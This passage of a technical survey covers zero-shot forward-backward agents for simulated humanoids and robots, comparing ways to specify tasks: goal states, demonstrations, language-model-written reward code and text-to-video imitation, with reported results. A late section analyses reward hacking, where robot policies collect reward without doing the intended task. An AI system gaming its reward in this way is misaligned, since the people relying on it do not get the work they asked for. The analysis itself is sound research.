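A demonstrator who starts in the middle of the corridor, walks to the right-hand end and stays there may want a reward of 1 only in that cell. But the same behaviour is optimal if both ends are worth 1, because they are equally far from the middle. From cell -1, the agent should walk right under the first reward but left under the second, where going left earns 10 and going right earns 8.1. The recording doesn't show which reward is correct, because the demonstrator never started from cell -1. A reward of 0 everywhere also explains the recording, since it makes every behaviour optimal.

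Each method resolves this ambiguity with a different assumption. Averaging B assumes that reward is proportional to relative time, and goal inference assumes a single goal. The action-likelihood method assumes only that the demonstrator behaves like one of the agent's policies, but several policies may take the same actions in the demonstrated states and differ elsewhere. A task vector also doesn't record the alternatives. Wantlin and colleagues' network estimates a probability for every goal, which could show that a demonstration is ambiguous, but their agent pursues only the most probable goal.

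Incidental details, such as a raised arm, are as ambiguous in a demonstration as in a goal state. Averaging over varied examples again dilutes them, so additional demonstrations should vary in everything that doesn't matter to the task. The finding that 100 demonstrations are no better than one doesn't contradict this, because each set came from a single trained policy and was scored on the reward that policy maximised.

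### Flawed demonstrators

Suppose a person wants to demonstrate walking to the right-hand end of the corridor but first walks from the middle to the left-hand end. They hesitate there for three steps, then walk all the way to the right-hand end, where the recording stops. The average position after the start is -0.78, so an averaged vector sends the agent to the left-hand end and keeps it there. A moving goal or window makes the agent repeat the detour but eventually brings it to the right-hand end.

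This is statement error, because the recording itself differs from what the person wants. Goal inference can correct some of it, since its model allows for occasional bad actions and the later steps in this example all point to the right. Systematic mistakes are harder to correct. If someone repeatedly searches the wrong drawer for a key, the most probable goal is the wrong drawer.

The experiments offer little evidence about such cases, because Pirotta et al. and Wantlin et al. both took their demonstrations from trained agents that performed the task well. Motion capture has different faults. Tirinzoni et al. report joints that flicker and body parts that pass through each other, which no simulated body can reproduce exactly. Averaging should smooth out random flicker, but a goal that changes with every frame passes the flicker on to the agent.

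### Motions the agent's body cannot make

A demonstration may also be good but too fast for the agent to follow. Suppose the corridor demonstrator paces between the ends at two cells per step, visiting cells 0, 2, 0 and -2 in turn, while the agent can move only one cell per step. With a window over the next two demonstrated cells, the agent goes right, left, left and right, so it swings between cells 1 and -1 and never touches an end. The window advances at every time step, even when the agent has fallen behind. If the person only wanted the agent to touch both ends, it could have done so by pacing at half the demonstrator's speed.

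When the demonstrator has a different body, the poses must first be converted with a standard technique called retargeting, which turns a human motion into joint positions within the robot's joint limits. An FB agent can then apply B to the converted poses, but B is specific to one robot. Do and colleagues extended the Unitree G1's task vectors to other humanoids by retargeting each motion to every robot on the same timeline. Each frame of another robot's motion then has a matching G1 frame, and a single encoder learns to produce the G1's task vector from the other robot's pose.

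Training this encoder takes less than an hour on one graphics card, but each new robot also needs a controller that can follow the vectors, which takes about ten more hours to train. When the researchers left one robot out of the encoder's training, tracking on that robot still reached up to 89% of the level on the robots included. This worked for robots of similar build. *RLZero* instead imitates video by replacing each frame with the most similar observation from the agent's own recordings. With either method, the agent may be able to reach each pose but not make the movement between them.

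## Language translated into reward code

The instruction "stand still with your right hand raised" specifies only the two things that matter, whereas a goal state or a recording must also include details that don't. One way to turn such an instruction into a task vector is to translate it into reward code first.

A language model receives the sentence and a list of variables that describe a state, such as the height of each hand. It writes a short function that takes a state and returns a number. Running the function on every state in a stored bank gives each state a reward label. The labelled states then become a task vector z in the usual way, for example through the FB average.

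Three systems from 2023 used language models to write reward code for agents that were not zero-shot. *Language to Rewards* gave the code to a planner, which searched for actions that would earn a high reward. *Text2Reward* and *Eureka* trained a new policy for each reward program, and *Eureka* also had the language model revise its programs based on results in simulation. Each new program required another search or training run.

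A zero-shot agent can use the code immediately, because a new program requires only relabelling the stored states and computing a new vector. In *InterEvolve*, converting a reward into a vector takes about a millisecond with a bank of 50,000 states. The drawback is that the agent never trains on the reward and receives only a single vector summarising how the code scored those states.

### A small mistake in the code

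For the instruction above, a language model might write this function:

```python
def reward(s):
    still = s.body_speed < 0.1
    raised = s.right_hand_height > s.head_height
    return still + raised
```

Python counts a true condition as 1, so the reward is 0, 1 or 2. The code runs and gives the highest reward to states in which the robot stands still with its hand raised. The plus sign is a mistake, because the instruction requires both conditions and the sum also rewards states that meet only one.

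An agent trained afresh on this reward would probably still learn to do both, since that earns 2 per step instead of 1. A zero-shot agent is more vulnerable. Suppose its bank contains 10,000 states, few of which show a raised hand:

| State of the robot | Number in the bank | Reward with + | Reward with × |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still, hand down | 2,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving, hand raised | 200 | 1 | 0 |
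| Standing still, hand raised | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Moving, hand down | 7,780 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward code adds the two conditions, the 20 correct states supply only 40 of the 2,240 points of reward, or 1.8%. Most of the average comes from ordinary standing, so an agent with short vectors may well stand with its hand down. Multiplying the conditions instead leaves only the correct states in the average.

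The sentence is the instruction here, so a mistake in translating it into code counts as encoding error, not statement error.

### Programs with stages

*InterEvolve*, from October 2026, tests reward code on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that moves boxes. The controller is BFM-Zero with added inputs that describe an object, and it stays frozen. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a program for each task with up to three stages, each with a reward function and a condition that ends it. The program also contains adjustable numbers, such as the weights of the reward terms and the thresholds in the conditions.

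One program places a box on a table 0.65 metres high and lets go. With rounded weights, the reward in its first stage is

1.46 × (box above 0.85 m) × (hands near box) + 0.44 × (box velocity towards target) − 0.21 × (box speed)

where the first two brackets are smooth scores between 0 and 1. The stage ends when the box is within about 20 centimetres of its target. The second stage rewards the robot for moving its hands away from the box and penalises any movement of the box or the robot. The first term multiplies height by hand contact for the same reason that the earlier example needed a product. A height term alone would favour states in which the box is in the air but nobody is holding it.

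The researchers drew the bank of states once, from recordings of the controller's training, and used it for every program. For each state, they stored B(s) and the variables that reward code may read. The task vector is the average of B(s) over the bank, rescaled to the standard length, with each state weighted by

r(s) × e^(10 r(s))

Tirinzoni and colleagues use this same exponential weighting. In the earlier example with the misplaced plus sign, it would count each correct state about 44,000 times as much as a half-correct one, which would hide the mistake.

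The code reads two sets of variables, one from the bank of stored states and one from the current situation. The direction from the box to its target, for example, depends on where the box is now and which way the robot is facing. If the target lies straight ahead, the velocity term favours stored states in which the box moves forward. After the robot turns right, the target lies to its left, and the same line of code favours states in which the box moves left. The system therefore recalculates z at every control step, 50 times a second.

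### Rewriting programs after seeing the outcome

Before the first attempt, a parser that uses a language model turns the request into a fixed list of checks. If the request is to put down a box, the checks can require the box to end within 0.3 metres of its target and the robot's hands to end more than 0.35 metres from the box. The model that writes the programs can't change the checks, so it can't make a task easier by redefining success.

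In each round, this model receives the request, the scene, the checks, the best program so far and a report on how that program did. The report lists which check fails most and how long each stage lasted. It might show, for instance, that a stage took 0.66 seconds of a 14-second run because its end condition held almost immediately. The model then writes several new programs, and a numerical search called CMA-ES adjusts each program's weights and thresholds over 192 simulated attempts.

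The best new program then competes with the current best three times from each of 64 starting positions. It replaces the current best only if its advantage is larger than the normal variation between runs. This helps avoid keeping edits that happened to work once.

The researchers tested eight families of tasks, each from 64 starting positions that the search had not used. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every check. The table compares the final programs with two kinds of fixed-structure program in which CMA-ES tuned only the numbers.

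| Success (%) | Written by a person, tuned | Model's first program, tuned | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a mark | 96.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Carry chest-high | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Carry waist-high | 0.0 | 40.6 | 100.0 |
| Turn the box onto another side | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.3 |
| Lift onto a support | 29.7 | 68.8 | 92.2 |
| Push between two walls | 0.0 | 25.0 | 73.4 |
| Push past a pillar | 0.0 | 4.7 | 71.9 |
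| Kick to a mark | 17.2 | 37.5 | 59.4 |
| Average | 18.0 | 34.6 | 86.5 |

Without tuning, the averages were 8.0% for the human-written programs and 32.2% for the model's first programs. The 32.2% is the fairest measure of zero-shot use, because the agent ran each program without any trials. Reaching 86.5% took about 2.1 hours on a graphics card and roughly 13,600 simulated attempts per task family. The controller didn't change during that time, so it already had the necessary skills, but the first programs didn't make it use them.

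The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.5 |
| No description of the scene | 78.7 |
| New programs from scratch in each round | 68.9 |
| One starting position during the search | 68.4 |
| No numerical tuning | 51.6 |
| Only one stage per program | 44.7 |

Writing new programs from scratch still doubled the score of the tuned first programs. Much of the gain therefore comes from making several attempts with feedback, and the rest comes from repairing the best program instead of replacing it. Progress was uneven, and fixing one check sometimes broke another. Average success rose from 32.2% to 75.0% in the first round of revision and to 76.8% in the second, fell to 73.6% in the third, and ended at 86.5%.

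The finished programs depended on the box used in the search. When the researchers ran them unchanged on three other boxes, average success was between 36% and 59%. The success rate for pushing to a mark fell from 100% to 0% on all three. Adapting the programs by hand raised the averages to between 79% and 89%.

The researchers also ran kicking and pushing on a physical G1. The robot replayed the task vectors from a simulated run instead of running the code, while the controller reacted to the measured position of the box.

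### Code that does not run, and code that does nothing

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, 2026) examined how often generated reward code is usable. They had GPT-4o write rewards for three simulated settings: delivering rescue supplies, moving food to a sink and making a salad. The faults in the code carry over to zero-shot agents, but the results on behaviour don't carry over directly, because the researchers trained new agents on the rewards.

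Programs often contained syntax errors or referred to variables that didn't exist. One cause was instructions that depended on information missing from the state. The rescue robot, for example, was supposed to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the other. Its state showed what it was carrying but not what it had delivered last, so the model often invented a variable for the last delivery. Programs that could also read the robot's current and previous subtask had fewer errors in all three settings.

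Such errors are easy to catch. Qian and colleagues requested eight programs at a time and kept those that compiled and used only permitted variables. At least one program in each batch passed. *InterEvolve* also rejects invalid code before running it.

Reward code can run without errors and still fail to express the instruction. One of the rescue programs set the type of the last delivery to -1, with a comment that the real value would come from context, then gave a bonus for picking up an object of that type. Every object type has a code of 0 or above, so the robot could never earn the bonus. In a zero-shot agent, the task vector would omit half of the instruction, with no error message. A salad program swapped rows and columns, so when the agent reached up, the code checked the counter to the agent's left.

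### Weights between terms and the scale of the reward

A program can contain the right terms with the wrong weights. If the penalty for moving a box quickly is too large, the behaviour with the highest reward may be to leave the box where it is. In an ablation, removing numerical tuning cut success from 86.5% to 51.6%. But tuning the model's first programs raised their success only from 32.2% to 34.6%, because better weights can't add a missing stage or term.

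The scale of the reward affects the rescaled vector with exponential weights, but not with a plain average. Multiplying every reward by 3 has the same effect as raising β from 10 to 30 in the weight e^(βr). The researchers varied β for a program that moves a box using only the feet, with a bank of 50,000 states that included extra examples of kicking.

| β | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
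| States that carry 90% of the weight | 45,000 | 28,674 | 10,655 | 2,077 | 3 |
| Success (%) | 0.0 | 15.6 | 35.9 | 59.4 | 28.1 |

If β is too small, ordinary states outweigh the few that show a kick, and if it is too large, the vector depends on three states, which may be unrepresentative. A language model that wrote every reward three times too large would therefore cut success on this task by about half, even though the best behaviour would not change.

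A larger bank of states doesn't reliably raise the success rate. At β = 10, the rate was 65.6% with 100,000 states but 14.1% with 200,000, because most of the weight in the larger bank fell on far fewer states.

### Correct code for the wrong intention

A person who asks a robot to put a box on a table assumes that it will then let go. Code that rewards only the box's position is a reasonable reading of the request, but it gives the robot no reason to release the box. *InterEvolve* therefore includes a check on the distance between the hands and the box. Without it, the loop could accept a program that leaves the robot holding the box on the table. Keeping the checks fixed prevents the program writer from making them easier, but it also preserves any misunderstanding in them.

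People can catch some of these mistakes by watching what the robot does. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn task descriptions into simulator measurements. They watched the resulting motions and revised any definition that allowed an unintended solution, which took less than five hours per task.

One of their tasks was to lift a shutter, pass under it and stand up on the other side. In the best run of one method they tested, the robot crawled through on its torso and never stood up. The run didn't count as complete because the final definition required standing. It would have counted if the definition had required only reaching the other side.

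### Rewards about things the backward map cannot observe

Even correct reward code doesn't help if the reward depends on something that B doesn't receive as input. In the original BFM-Zero, B receives only the robot's joint positions and velocities and the positions, orientations and velocities of its body parts. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that a reward about a door, a cube or a contact force is not a function of these inputs, so no reward prompt can express it.

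Recording the objects in the bank doesn't solve the problem. Let b be the state of the body and o the state of an object. If B reads only b, the usual average becomes

z = E[r(b, o) B(b)] = E[r̄(b) B(b)]

where r̄(b) is the average reward over all bank states with the same body state. The object affects z only to the extent that its position goes along with particular body states.

Suppose the five-cell corridor also contains a box, which is equally likely to be in any cell wherever the agent is. If the reward is 1 when the box is in the right-hand cell, r̄ is 0.2 in every cell the agent can occupy. With two features, z is (0.2, 0). A reward for having the box in the left-hand cell gives the same z, so the two opposite instructions become identical. If the agent usually stood beside the box in the recordings, the reward for having the box in the right-hand cell would send the agent to the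 right, whether or not it brought the box along.

Swaminathan and colleagues show that this failure comes from task inference, not necessarily from motor skill. They kept BFM-Zero frozen and searched for task vectors in a simulator that could measure objects and contacts. The search proposes small changes to the robot's joint positions and calculates which changes in z would produce them. It simulates the resulting vectors, carries out the best one for 0.4 seconds, then starts again.

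In this way, the robot used a cube it was carrying to open a door in all ten runs, got past the shutter in seven and crossed a hurdle in three. BFM-Zero had never trained with objects, but suitable sequences of vectors existed. The search needs a simulator and many trials, so it isn't a zero-shot method.

The more direct solution is to let the agent observe objects during training. *InterEvolve* freezes the original BFM-Zero networks and adds trainable components to the policy, F and B. These components take as input an object's position, orientation and velocity, and vectors from 30 body parts to the nearest points on its surface. *InterEvolve* trains them on 3,866 recordings of people handling objects. When the robot had to follow new recordings with a large box, its success rate was 60%, compared with 8% for BFM-Zero. Versions without the object's state or without the surface vectors reached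 only 20% and 12%, though they also had less training.

*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives F and B information about an object and its contact with the hands. The state includes the distance and direction from the object to its goal, which a reward can use directly. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves, so their tests show what an object-aware agent can do with suitable rewards but not whether a language model could write them. The table compares I-BFM's success rates (%) with those of OmniContact, a method that plans motions and replans after a disturbance. The last two columns cover trials in which a strong push knocked the robot over halfway through the task.

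| Task | Object-aware agent | OmniContact | Object-aware agent, after a fall | OmniContact, after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a box | 94.3 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 1.3 |
| Push a box | 75.0 | 42.0 | 74.3 | 2.7 |
| Kick a box | 70.0 | 1.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 |

Part of this result comes from how Han and colleagues trained the policy. They gave it the next state and a state eight steps ahead as separate targets, instead of one average over the eight steps. With the average, success at carrying was 51.0%.

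In both systems, the added inputs describe a single object. A reward about a second box or a passing person would again depend on something that isn't in B's input.

### Tasks that are sequences

A task vector gives the agent one fixed command, so it can't express an instruction such as "touch the right-hand end of the corridor, then go to the left-hand end". The current cell alone doesn't show which move comes next, as with the demonstrator who paced the corridor. Swaminathan and colleagues give this as a second reason why a single prompt can't express their tasks, which have five to ten steps in a fixed order.

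Qian and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose two different subtasks lead to the same state, and the instruction requires a different next step after each. No reward based only on the current state and action can express that requirement, but a reward that also depends on the previous subtask can. In the rescue setting, 77% of the agents that completed the task with such rewards also followed the required order perfectly. Among those that completed it with ordinary rewards, the figure was 12.5%, which the researchers attribute to coincidence.

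A reward machine provides the missing memory. It is a set of stages, each with its own reward, and certain events move it from one stage to another. For the corridor, the first stage rewards cell 2, which gives z = (0.2, 0.283). When the agent reaches cell 2, the machine moves to a stage that rewards cell -2, and z becomes (0.2, -0.283). An agent that starts in the middle takes two steps right and then four left, as instructed.

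In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes such machines from task descriptions. It writes the diagram, the code that detects the events and a sentence describing each stage. Another model criticises the draft, and a person may also correct it. The resulting machines helped agents learn long tasks, such as gathering wood, stone and iron to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world.

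Those agents still needed reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind. Their policy receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's sentence, so it can reuse what it learned about similar stages. In one grid world, an agent trained on two tasks completed a third without further training because the third was made up of familiar subtasks. A zero-shot agent could use the same kind of machine by receiving a task vector for each stage, which is roughly how the staged programs in *InterEvolve* work.

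Han and colleagues also use one vector per phase, such as approaching, lifting, carrying and releasing. They choose the phase based on distance to the object, contact with it and task progress. If the robot drops the box, it can therefore return to an earlier phase, whereas with a program that only moves forward through the phases, it would continue as if it still held the box.

Combining stages that work separately is still difficult. *InterEvolve* gave the language model a library of eight finished programs and asked it to write programs for three longer tasks. After three rounds of revision, the robot moved a box between supports in 8 of 10 attempts, stacked two boxes in 4, and pushed a box by hand and then kicked it in 5. Without the library, the results were 0, 0 and 1. When the stored programs were run unchanged on the push-and-kick task, seven of the eight never succeeded, and the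 kicking program succeeded from 6.3% of the starting positions.

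## Language translated into an imagined demonstration

Some instructions are hard to write as reward code. "Strut like a horse" has no obvious formula in joint angles and speeds, but most people would recognise the movement in a video. *RLZero*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, turns such an instruction into a short video of the agent's own body and uses it as a demonstration.

### From a sentence to a task vector

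The video model follows a design that Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues introduced in *GenRL* (2024). It uses InternVideo2, an existing network that converts both video clips and sentences into vectors, and gives similar vectors to a clip and a sentence that describes it. The researchers run InternVideo2 on clips from the agent's recordings, which need no captions, and train a second network to rebuild each clip from its vector. When a person types an instruction, this second network receives the instruction's vector in place of a clip's and produces 32 frames.

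Sentence vectors tend to lie in a different region from clip vectors, even when they match in meaning. Mazzaglia and colleagues correct for this with a small extra network that moves a sentence's vector towards the clip region. They train the network to recover clip vectors from noisy copies, so this step needs no text either.

The imagined frames may be blurred or physically impossible, and the backward map B takes states as input rather than images. *RLZero* therefore replaces each frame with the most similar one in the agent's recordings. It measures similarity with SigLIP, an image-text network, and compares short runs of frames, usually three, because a single frame doesn't show speed. The recordings store joint positions and velocities with each image, so every match supplies a complete state.

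The task vector z is then the average of B over the matched states, as for any other demonstration. The whole process takes about 25 seconds, most of it spent searching for matching frames.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem in *RLZero* concerns the difference between what the agent does and what the video shows. Let ρ_π(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, ρₑ(s) the share of the matched frames that show s, and ρ(s) the share of the recordings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

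D(ρ_π, ρₑ) = sum over states of ρ_π(s) ln(ρ_π(s) / ρₑ(s))

is zero only if the policy visits states in exactly the proportions of the video. Multiplying and dividing by ρ(s) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

D(ρ_π, ρₑ) = −(average of ln(ρₑ/ρ) over the states the policy visits) + D(ρ_π, ρ)

The first part is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward ln(ρₑ/ρ). The second part measures how far the policy strays from the recordings. The theorem replaces the second part with a divergence that compares actions as well as states. This divergence is never smaller than the term it replaces, so the result is an upper bound.

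The researchers then drop the second part, arguing that an agent trained on the recordings can only produce behaviour close to them. The remaining reward gives z by the usual FB average, but estimating ρₑ/ρ requires training a classifier for each instruction. Using ρₑ/ρ as the reward, without the logarithm, avoids this and makes z the average of B over the matched states. The two versions performed almost equally well in tests.

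Dropping the second part matters more than this suggests. Suppose a video shows a robot jumping repeatedly, crouched in half the frames and airborne in the other half. Crouched states make up 5% of the recordings and airborne states 10%, so ρₑ/ρ is 10 for crouched states and 5 for airborne ones.

| Behaviour | Average of ln(ρₑ/ρ) | Divergence from recordings | Divergence from video |
|---|---|---|---|
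| Keeps jumping | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Stays crouched | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

Jumping matches the video perfectly, but staying crouched earns more reward. The simpler reward has the same flaw, averaging 10 for crouching and 7.5 for jumping. The bound is correct, but an agent that maximises only the reward part may move away from the imagined behaviour.

### Twenty-five instructions

*RLZero* tests its method on Walker, Quadruped, Cheetah and Stickman, a two-dimensional humanoid. It uses 25 instructions, such as "do lunges" and "bunny hop", and runs each with five random seeds. These instructions have no true reward function, so GPT-4o compares a video from the method under test with one from a base policy and chooses the one that fits the instruction better. The base policies were trained with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, using image-text similarity as the reward.

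| Method | Trains a policy for each instruction | Preferred to base policy (%) | Average matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLZero | No | 83.2 | 295 |
| GenRL | Yes | 76.8 | 246 |
| Image-text reward, IQL | Yes | 51.2 | 149 |
| Video-text reward, IQL | Yes | 44.8 | 119 |
| Video-text reward, TD3 | Yes | 40.0 | 88 |
| Image-text reward, TD3 (base) | Yes | – | 115 |

RLZero won 104 of its 125 comparisons and GenRL won 96, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The judge never compared the two directly. The difference in training time is much clearer, since GenRL trained for three to five hours on each instruction.

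The base policy is easy to beat. When Mazzaglia and colleagues tested the same kind of policy on tasks with known rewards, it scored 0.23 on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for an expert, while GenRL scored 0.80. They used different recordings, but the result suggests that RLZero could win most comparisons without carrying out the instructions well. The judge had to pick a winner even if both videos were poor.

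The researchers justify using this judge by citing an earlier study in which such models agreed with people up to 79.3% of the time, but they didn't check the judge's choices against people's on these videos. Newer models still make simple mistakes about robot videos. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five out of five to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and two out of five to one that successfully opened a drawer. In *D&A* (2026), researchers showed GPT-5.3 a robot folding a shirt, described the task as "unfolding the shirt" and asked it for a reward at each moment. The model wrote code that rewarded any change between frames.

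The matching score uses a classifier trained to tell the matched states from the rest of the recordings, and adds up the classifier's estimate of ρₑ/ρ over the agent's run. RLZero's task vector represents this same reward, whereas the other methods trained on different ones, so the comparison favours RLZero. The score also does not measure whether the imagined video is correct, so an agent that faithfully copies the wrong movement can still score highly.

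The two measures sometimes rank the methods differently. For Stickman's lunges, the judge preferred RLZero in all five comparisons, although the base policy had a higher average matching score (250 versus 191).

### Starting from a real video

A person who already has a video can skip the imagining step. The researchers tested RLZero this way on 17 clips from YouTube and video generators, including yoga poses, a cartwheel and a cat doing a handstand. They used Stickman for ten clips and the simulated humanoid of Tirinzoni and colleagues for seven. They compared RLZero with SMODICE, which trains a new policy for each clip. GPT-4o rated RLZero better in 80% of the Stickman comparisons and all of the humanoid ones.

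SMODICE learned from the same matched frames, so wrong matches worsened both methods' results. Most of the clips show a held pose, which an averaged vector can represent more easily than a sequence of poses. The humanoid's matching scores also ranged only from 199.86 to 199.92 across all seven clips, which included running and a plank, so they are little help in judging how well the agent copied each one.

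### Scoring images against the text

The imagined video is unnecessary if a network can score the agent's images directly. CLIP and SigLIP turn an image and a sentence into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as the reward. A zero-shot agent could label its recorded states with these rewards and compute z in the usual way.

The similarity scores tend to differ very little between states. Suppose the cells of the corridor, from left to right, score 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 for similarity to the instruction. With two features, z is (0.912, 0.011), so nearly all of it is a constant that gives the agent no reason to move. From the middle cell, the estimated value of moving right is 9.27, against 9.26 for waiting one step first. Small errors in the agent's forecasts could hide this difference. Subtracting the average score from each cell's score removes the constant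 and leaves only the preference for cells further right.

In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) make a similar correction by penalising similarity to the starting image. On recordings of successful robot tasks, their score rose from one stage to the next 72% of the time. Computing the score takes about five milliseconds per image, but they add it to a hand-written reward and still train a policy for each task.

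Similarity works better for poses than for movements. In tests on Walker by Mazzaglia and colleagues, TD3 with image-text rewards reached 0.93 of an expert's score for standing, but only 0.14 for walking and 0.09 for running. Scoring short clips instead of single images raised the scores to 0.88 for walking and 0.35 for running. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that a CLIP reward produced no progress on any grid-world task they tried, perhaps because CLIP handles spatial relations and abstract images poorly.

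*RLZero* also reports that video-text similarity was an unreliable measure of success. It was often high for behaviour that looked nothing like what the instruction described. It averaged 0.933 for RLZero and 0.908 for the base policies, although the two differed greatly in the judge's assessments.

### Mapping text straight to a vector

A network can also learn to produce the task vector z directly from the sentence, with no video in between. *RLZero* trains a small network to do this, using short clips of the agent running with random task vectors. InternVideo2 converts each clip into a vector, and the network learns to predict the task vector from it. The training target is the average of B over the clip rather than the original random vector, because several random vectors could have produced the same behaviour. At test time, the network receives the vector of a sentence instead of a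 clip.

On Walker's seven instructions, this version won 65.7% of comparisons with the base policies, while the version with imagined videos won 91.4%. It did as well on lying down and lunges, and slightly better on cartwheels. Most of the drop came from strutting, crawling and "run like a human", where it won one of five comparisons instead of all five. Random task vectors may rarely produce these movements, which would have left the network few examples to learn from.

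A direct map works better when people have already described many motions. In *Plan, Don't Pose*, Shvetsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) trained one, called Text2BFM, for a humanoid FB agent. They used two collections of captioned human motions, the larger of which has 14,616 motions and 44,970 descriptions. Text2BFM first converts each motion into a sequence of task vectors, each an average of B over the next few frames. An encoder compresses this sequence to about an eighth of its length and learns to place it near its description. A generator learns to produce compressed sequences from text, and a decoder expands them into task vectors for the frozen agent. Training the encoder and generator takes 45 hours on one graphics card, but a new sentence requires no further training.

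Text2BFM matched motions to descriptions better than earlier text-to-motion systems. A separate network ranked descriptions by how well they fitted each generated motion, and the correct one came in the top three 87.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best earlier system. However, Text2BFM's motions were much less like real human movement. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real motions (lower is better), it scored 1.17, while the best earlier system scored 0.045. Shvetsov and colleagues attribute the lower realism to the frozen agent and its simulator. They also note that the agent had learned from motion data that the earlier systems lacked.

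Replacing the compressed sequence with a single average lowered the top-three rate to 78.6% and doubled the difference from real motions. This is further evidence that averaging loses the order of events, which also limits RLZero. Even with a sequence, Text2BFM handled long instructions poorly, performing three actions in the right order only 39.5% of the time. Generating each action separately and joining the results raised this to 67.1%, though that version had the advantage of being given the boundaries between actions.

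Captions of human motion are plentiful, but few exist for a simulated cheetah or a new robot. A direct map from text may also do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. *TeNet* (2026) generates a policy from text without an FB agent. On tasks outside its training set, the version trained on text alone did worse than an agent that received recorded trajectories.

### What the video reveals

RLZero's video model is small, and it failed to generate videos of Walker kicking, Cheetah doing a front roll and Stickman raising a hand. Results also depended on the wording of the instruction. The researchers chose the 25 test instructions partly with the model's abilities in mind, so failures would probably be more common with instructions from other people.

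Matching can fail even when the imagined video is good. SigLIP sometimes matched frames because their backgrounds looked similar, and it confused body parts of similar shape. For example, Walker's head and legs look nearly alike, so an upright pose could match an upside-down one.

*Imagine2Real* (2026) generates a video from a photograph and a sentence. Instead of searching for similar frames, it tracks the robot's base, its hands and the object through the video. The controller that follows these paths was trained for that purpose and is not an FB agent. The system carried a box successfully in 82.7% of attempts. The video doesn't show true distances, so the system needs motion-capture cameras to set the scale.

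*RLZero* argues that people can "declare failures before they happen" by inspecting the imagined video and the matched frames. This is an advantage over a bare task vector, which people can't read. A person who asks for a kick and sees no kick in the video can reword the instruction before the agent moves. But the paper doesn't measure how often people would spot a failure in advance.

Inspection also can't reveal what happens after matching. Even if the video shows an agent pacing the corridor and every match is correct, the averaged vector can make the agent stand still. One of the researchers' experiments shows a similar limit. They replaced the FB agent with one trained by another method, leaving the video model and the search for matching frames unchanged. On 19 instructions, the share of wins fell from 84.2% to 71.6%, and for "run like a human" it fell from five out of five to two out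 of five, a drop that inspecting the frames would not have predicted.

### Does imitation prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means collecting a high reward through behaviour that the person didn't want. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found an example in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* when they trained a robot arm using only a vision-language model's judgements of whether the arm had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up a nut that it was supposed to fit into place. They reduced such errors by having another model rewrite the instruction until the first model's judgements better matched the labels on a few demonstrations.

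*RLZero* says that its method bypasses reward hacking because imitation has a unique solution that matches the imagined behaviour. The method does remove the route to reward hacking that Gumbsch and colleagues observed, because SigLIP only chooses among existing recordings and the agent can't learn to produce new images that fool it. But the search can still choose a wrong match, because it selects the highest of millions of similarity scores and a frame may score highly for the wrong reason, as in the upside-down matches.

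The claim of a unique solution applies to matching the video's proportions exactly, which RLZero doesn't do. Its agent still maximises a reward. The robot that stays crouched instead of jumping gets more of that reward while ignoring half of the video, which a person would reasonably call reward hacking.

The experiments don't show how often this happens. The policies trained on similarity scores did badly, but either hacking or uninformative scores could explain that. A direct test would give RLZero tasks with known rewards and check whether the agent ever gets a high imitation reward while failing the task.

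## Measured results for one agent given different forms of instruction

Testing every form of instruction on one agent, with the same weights throughout, rules out differences in training as an explanation for differences in scores. Four humanoid projects allow this comparison for rewards, goal poses and motions to follow. Meta Motivo, by Tirinzoni and colleagues, controls a simulated human body, and BFM-Zero controls a Unitree G1 robot. CrossBFM, by Do and colleagues, passes the G1's task vectors on to other robots, and *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a depth camera so that the G1 can cross stairs and slopes. None of the four reports scores for instructions in words.

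### Meta Motivo against specialists

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 human motions held out of training. They also trained a separate specialist from scratch for each reward, pose and motion. The relative score compares Meta Motivo with the best specialist on each task, averaged over tasks, so 1 means equal performance. The last column is for a later version with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million.

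| Form | Measure | Meta Motivo | Specialists | Relative score | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Total reward, at most 300 | 151.7 | 249.7 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Goal pose | Share of attempts that reach it | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Goal pose | Average closeness, 0 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Motion | Share followed from start to finish | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Motion | Distance from the motion (lower is better) | 1.39 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

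An attempt counts as reaching a pose if the body comes close to it at any moment. Average closeness is measured over the whole attempt, so it is higher when the agent arrives early and stays. The distance in the last row is the looser measure because it allows for differences in timing.

The paper reports that the agent achieved 73.4% of the specialists' performance overall. That figure is the plain average of seven relative scores, four of which are for motions because the researchers also scored the training motions. Giving rewards, poses and motions equal weight lowers it to about 68%.

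A specialist for a single task is a demanding standard, so a fairer comparison is with one agent trained to reach any pose it is given. That agent reached 44% of the poses, slightly fewer than Meta Motivo, but followed more of the test motions (91%). This suggests that accepting rewards as well makes Meta Motivo no worse at reaching poses but somewhat less accurate at following motions.

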